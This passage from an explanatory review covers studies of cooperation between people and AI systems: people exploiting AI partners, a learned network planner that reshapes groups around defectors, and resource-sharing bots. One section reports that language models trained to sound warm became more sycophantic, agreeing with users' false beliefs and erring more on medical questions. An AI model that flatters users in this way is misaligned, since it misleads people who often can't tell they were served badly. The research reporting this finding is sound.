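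The evidence is much stronger for the trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. For those two, Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold. In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues found no difference between human and artificial partners in prisoner's dilemmas played once. When people played repeatedly, they cooperated less with the artificial agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

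A program has no use for money, but the agent in that experiment played on behalf of a human, and people exploited it anyway. Karpus and colleagues likewise told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. Weaker guilt may partly explain this. In another game, where the partner had first taken a risk to be kind, 43% of people repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI, and those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

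Separating the two roles in a trust game makes these results easier to reconcile with the evidence on warmth. The first player gains by trusting a partner who will repay. Karpus and colleagues found that 74% of people in this role trusted a human and 78% trusted an AI, much like the equal transfers that Samson and Zaleskiewicz found for warm players. The difference between human and AI partners appeared in the second player's role, where repaying costs money and brings nothing back. People seem willing to rely on a considerate AI but less willing to be considerate in return. An agent that attracts partners by being warm may therefore also attract people who take advantage of it.

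Conversation may reduce the machine penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let 126 people chat with the language model GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation was high and, at first, comparable to that between humans. However, the human pairs came from an earlier experiment by other researchers, so differences in the participants or set-ups could hide a penalty.

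### A warm tone and shared interests

In the games above, warmth mainly meant that a partner served your interests, or that somebody told you it did. A chatbot can also seem warm because of how it writes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests what happens when developers train models to write this way.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten answers. People rated the retrained models' answers as warmer than the original models' answers. The researchers tested the original and retrained models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

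The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The increase was largest on the medical questions, at 8.6 points. When the user expressed sadness, the average gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users' false beliefs. When users stated such a belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

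Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

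The five models date from 2024, and the researchers used a simple training method. They don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

When someone asks a medical question, an AI that shares their interests corrects them if they are wrong. The warm models seemed friendlier but served users worse because they corrected them less often. Unlike a player in Coins, a user who asks about a drug often can't tell when the AI has served them badly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities.

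## The network experiment: an AI that recommends who should be linked

An AI can also affect cooperation without being anyone's partner. In a 2023 experiment, McKee and colleagues trained a social planner, a program that recommends which links in a group to make or break, and tested it on groups of 16 people. The planner couldn't cooperate or defect, and it couldn't force anyone to accept a link.

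### One round of the game

Each round starts as in the game that Shirado and Christakis used. Players either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them, and cooperating costs a player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. The planner then receives a map of the current links and everyone's latest choice, and recommends that certain pairs make or break a link. Players accept or refuse, and the next round begins on the updated network. The rules allow any pattern of links, from none at all to a link between every pair of players.

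Groups played 15 rounds for real money, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Only the 74.2% of recruits who passed a test on the rules took part. The software removed players who stopped responding, so the average group finished with 14.6 members.

### Training on simulated people

The researchers trained the planner on simulated players for up to 50 million rounds per run. They fitted these players to the choices of people who had played without the trained planner.

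Each simulated player *i* had a fixed disposition to cooperate, θᵢ, drawn at random from a bell curve. From the second round on, it cooperated with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁xₛ + β₂xₙ + β₃xᵣ + θᵢ))

where xₛ is the number of neighbours, xₙ the number who cooperate and xᵣ the proportion who cooperate. The β values, which the researchers estimated from the human data, set how much each of these matters. The formula turns the sum in the inner brackets into a probability: a sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 1 gives 73%. In the first round, when players know nothing about their neighbours, only the disposition varied between players. Four more numbers set how likely a simulated player was to accept a recommendation to make or break a link with a cooperator or a defector.

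This formula does not include money. Simulated players never compare their earnings with anyone else's, and they change their behaviour only because their neighbourhood changes. The simulation would therefore not discourage a planner from letting defectors earn more than cooperators.

The formula also suggests that a good strategy might be to put a defector in a small neighbourhood full of cooperators, if the simulated players had the same tendencies as people in earlier experiments. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, notes that those people defected more when they had more neighbours, and cooperated more when a larger number or proportion of their neighbours did.

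The GraphNet planner is named after its neural network, which processes graphs (sets of points and the links between them). The network took in information about the group as a whole, each player and each link, combined it in two steps, and produced probabilities for the possible recommendations. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so its only information about them came from the current links and latest choices.

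The reward combined the group's capital with a measure of recommendation quality. Each neighbour of a cooperator added a net 0.05 to the group's capital per round, so the reward favoured cooperation and many links for cooperators.

McKee and colleagues ran the training 30 times from different random starting points. The planners all learned similar strategies and kept cooperation high in simulated groups, so the strategy was probably not a fluke of one run. But they were all trained on the same kind of simulated player, so any flaw in that simulation would have affected them all. The researchers picked one of the successful planners to test on people.

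### Results with human groups

They compared the GraphNet planner with three simpler conditions. Across all four, 69.5% of players cooperated in the first round.

| Condition | Groups (people) | Recommendations | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11 (176) | None | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 (208) | Change a random 30% of possible links | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 (176) | Separate defectors from cooperators, link cooperators, change a random 5% of possible links | 61.2% |
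| GraphNet planner | 13 (208) | Learned in training | 77.7% |

Only the GraphNet planner raised cooperation over the course of the game, and it did significantly better than each of the other conditions. Its groups also accumulated a lot of capital and divided it fairly equally.

Clustering did worse in this experiment than earlier work would suggest. The bots that Shirado and Christakis used to help people drop defectors raised cooperation to 79.4%, slightly above the GraphNet planner's final figure. But the bots also gave each person a reliably cooperative neighbour, and the games were twice as long. The GraphNet planner clearly beat DeepMind's version of clustering, but another version might match it.

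The researchers also couldn't assign everyone at random across all four conditions, which slightly weakens the comparison. They built the simulated players from data on the three simpler conditions, so at least some of those groups must have played before the GraphNet planner existed. However, differences between the people recruited at different times would have to be large to explain a gap of more than 16 points.

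### What the planner recommended

The planner's recommendations depended heavily on what the two players had just done.

| Latest choices | Chance of recommending a link if there is none | Chance of recommending a break if there is a link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

A defecting neighbour lowers the proportion of cooperators around a player, which makes the player less likely to cooperate later. Breaking a link between two defectors can therefore help, even though they neither benefit nor harm each other directly. The clustering planner had no rule for breaking such links.

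As the game went on, the planner made fewer recommendations to link cooperators with defectors and more to break such links. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds, compared with 0.9 in the last four.

The result was a core–periphery network, which has a densely linked core and a periphery whose members link mainly to the core. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. By the final round, cooperators had on average 6.2 more neighbours than defectors. A typical defector had a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators, while a typical cooperator had many neighbours of both kinds.

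Assortative mixing was close to zero under the GraphNet planner (−0.06) and only slightly positive under the clustering planner (0.10), so DeepMind's clustering groups were not a very strong test of what happens when cooperators and defectors really separate.

McKee and colleagues call the learned strategy conciliatory, in contrast to earlier strategies that exclude defectors. This is partly fair, because defectors kept cooperative neighbours. But they had far fewer neighbours than cooperators did, and they earned 0.10 less per round for every cooperative neighbour they lost.

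### Why would a defector start cooperating?

Under the GraphNet planner, cooperation rose even though the average defector never earned less than the average cooperator. If exclusion works by making defection unprofitable, defectors should end up earning less. In the clustering groups, defectors' earnings advantage did gradually disappear.

An invented example shows why this is puzzling. A defector on the edge of the network has three neighbours, who all cooperate, and earns 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 in a round. A cooperator in the core has eight neighbours, seven of whom cooperate, and also earns 7 × 0.10 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.30. If the defector switched to cooperating, they would earn only 0.30 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so their immediate payoff gives them a reason to keep defecting.

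A patient defector might still gain by switching to cooperation, because cooperators receive more recommendations for new links. A cooperator with 12 neighbours, 11 of them cooperative, would earn 1.10 − 0.60 = 0.50 a round. The average payoffs don't rule out this motive, because the average for defectors presumably includes people in the core who have just defected and still have most of their neighbours. With 11 cooperative neighbours, such a person would earn 1.10 for a round and raise the average, even if long-term defectors on the edge earned much less.

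McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also matter, but they did not measure people's motives. The planner's success with real groups shows that the simulated players were realistic enough to train on. It doesn't show why people respond to their neighbours as they do, since a formula based on neighbours' choices could describe people who are conforming, trying to be fair or hoping for future links.

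People probably also differ in how easily they change. Zhu looked for signs of this in older data on 1,462 people who had played a similar game. Defectors who took longer to decide were more likely to cooperate in the next round, with 44% higher odds when they took about 2.7 times as long. Slower cooperators were more likely to defect. A planner could in principle use decision times to find the defectors most likely to change. But slower defectors were less willing than faster ones to accept new links, so they might refuse more of the planner's recommendations.

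### Which parts of the strategy matter?

Neural networks are hard to interpret, so the planner might have depended on something more complicated than the pattern in its recommendations. To test this, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple program, the encouragement planner, that copied the pattern using only the pair's latest choices and the round number. For instance, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the final round.

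In 14 new groups with 224 people in total, the encouragement planner raised cooperation about as much as the GraphNet planner did and produced the same core–periphery structure. The researchers needed deep learning to find the strategy, but they could carry it out with a short table of probabilities.

Both planners also created unusually dense networks, which might have been the real reason for their success. The researchers tested this possibility with two more planners. A "neutral" planner, tested with 192 people in 12 groups, produced about as many links as the GraphNet planner but ignored players' choices. Another, tested with 208 people in 13 groups, created as many links as it could. Cooperation fell with both planners, and with the one that maximised links it fell even more steeply than in static networks. This makes sense because a cooperator linked to all 15 other players pays 0.75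 per round and cannot avoid any defectors.

Density alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But these experiments don't show that the gentle treatment of defectors was essential. The encouragement planner copied the whole strategy, and the neutral planner dropped every part that depended on choices. The clustering planner treated defectors more harshly, but its networks were also sparser. A more direct test would keep the dense links between cooperators and cut defectors off completely. If cooperation still rose, gentle treatment would matter less than McKee and colleagues think.

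### Small groups and limited control

These groups were small, anonymous and short-lived. By round 15, the GraphNet planner had become much less generous to defectors, and nobody knows whether cooperation would have stayed high for another 15 rounds. The game also had no penalty for changing links, whereas ending a friendship or changing teams can have downsides. McKee and colleagues hope that graph neural networks could extend the approach to very large networks, since other researchers have used them on networks with millions of members. Extending it would require reliable information about who cooperates. The game supplied this automatically, but a real community could often get it only by monitoring people.

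Participants could refuse any recommendation, and McKee and colleagues treat these decisions as revealed preferences, much like partner choice in Coins. This gave participants only limited control, however, because they could not opt out of the planner and stay in the game. The researchers suggest that future studies allow this, and ask who should direct and fund such planners.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI systems that design social and economic rules, warns that opaque algorithms that shape human interactions can have harmful side effects, such as polarised opinions on social media. The encouragement planner is at least easy to inspect, but a community would still have to decide whether it wants a program that moves people to the edge of the network for defecting.

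### Later planners and bots

A planner can also influence cooperation by deciding who receives resources. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested this idea with 4,952 people in groups of four. A shared pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the planner hands out some of the pool, and players decide how much of their share to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it empties.

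Simple rules did badly. When every player received an equal share, people could keep everything without being shut out, and only 5% of games reached the final round with all four players still receiving units. When shares matched what players had last returned, anyone who returned nothing was shut out for good, and no game ended with all four players still taking part.

The learned planner also shut out defectors, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Like the GraphNet planner, it penalized defectors but gave them a chance to cooperate again. It was stricter when the pool was low and divided it more equally when it was full. Players earned more in total than under any of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional one.

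Koster and colleagues then condensed the strategy into a rule that mixes equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool, so it is about 10% when the pool holds 180 units and almost zero at 100. The rule matched the first learned planner's total earnings, with less inequality. A retrained planner later earned somewhat more than the rule, but players still preferred the rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly explain this preference, because they described how the rule worked but gave only the goal of the learned planner.

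A later simulation gives another reason to prefer simple rules. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner to divide resources in networks of 50 simulated players. It brought cooperation close to 100% on one type of network it had trained on. In much longer games on newly generated networks, its performance became less stable, and on two of the four network types cooperation rose and then declined. A simpler rule, based on the planner's learned strategy, took account of local resources and the number of neighbours and kept cooperation high on all four types. The GraphNet planner could have a similar weakness in networks unlike those it trained on.

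In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) asked how many bots a network should contain. They also used mathematics and simulations rather than human participants. In their model, bots occupy random positions in a network, and the other players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Some bots reward cooperation and punish defection, while others have no effect on anyone's payoff.

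For bots that reward and punish, cooperation becomes more common than defection in the long run once the share of bots exceeds

((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

where c is the cost of cooperating, b the benefit and k the number of neighbours. With DeepMind's payoffs (c/b = 0.5) and four neighbours each, the threshold is one third. More bots help only up to a point. In the main example, which used a lower cost, cooperation peaked when bots held about 40–50% of positions. Beyond that, they broke up clusters of cooperators and stopped cooperation from spreading between the other players.

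These figures depend on how people change their behaviour. Both simulations assume that players tend to copy higher earners. In DeepMind's groups, however, cooperation rose even though defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average. If people had mainly copied high earners, they would probably have moved towards defection.

The model also leaves out how people react to bots. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* found in experiments with people that they helped less when they knew their network contained bots, largely because they saw bots as less deserving of help. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found in experiments with 4,171 people that playing with a bot also made participants less cooperative towards their next human partner. Bots that repaid cooperation with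 cooperation and defection with defection encouraged people to cooperate, while uncooperative bots made them less cooperative towards the next person. The share of bots that works best in the model could therefore be too high for a group of real people.
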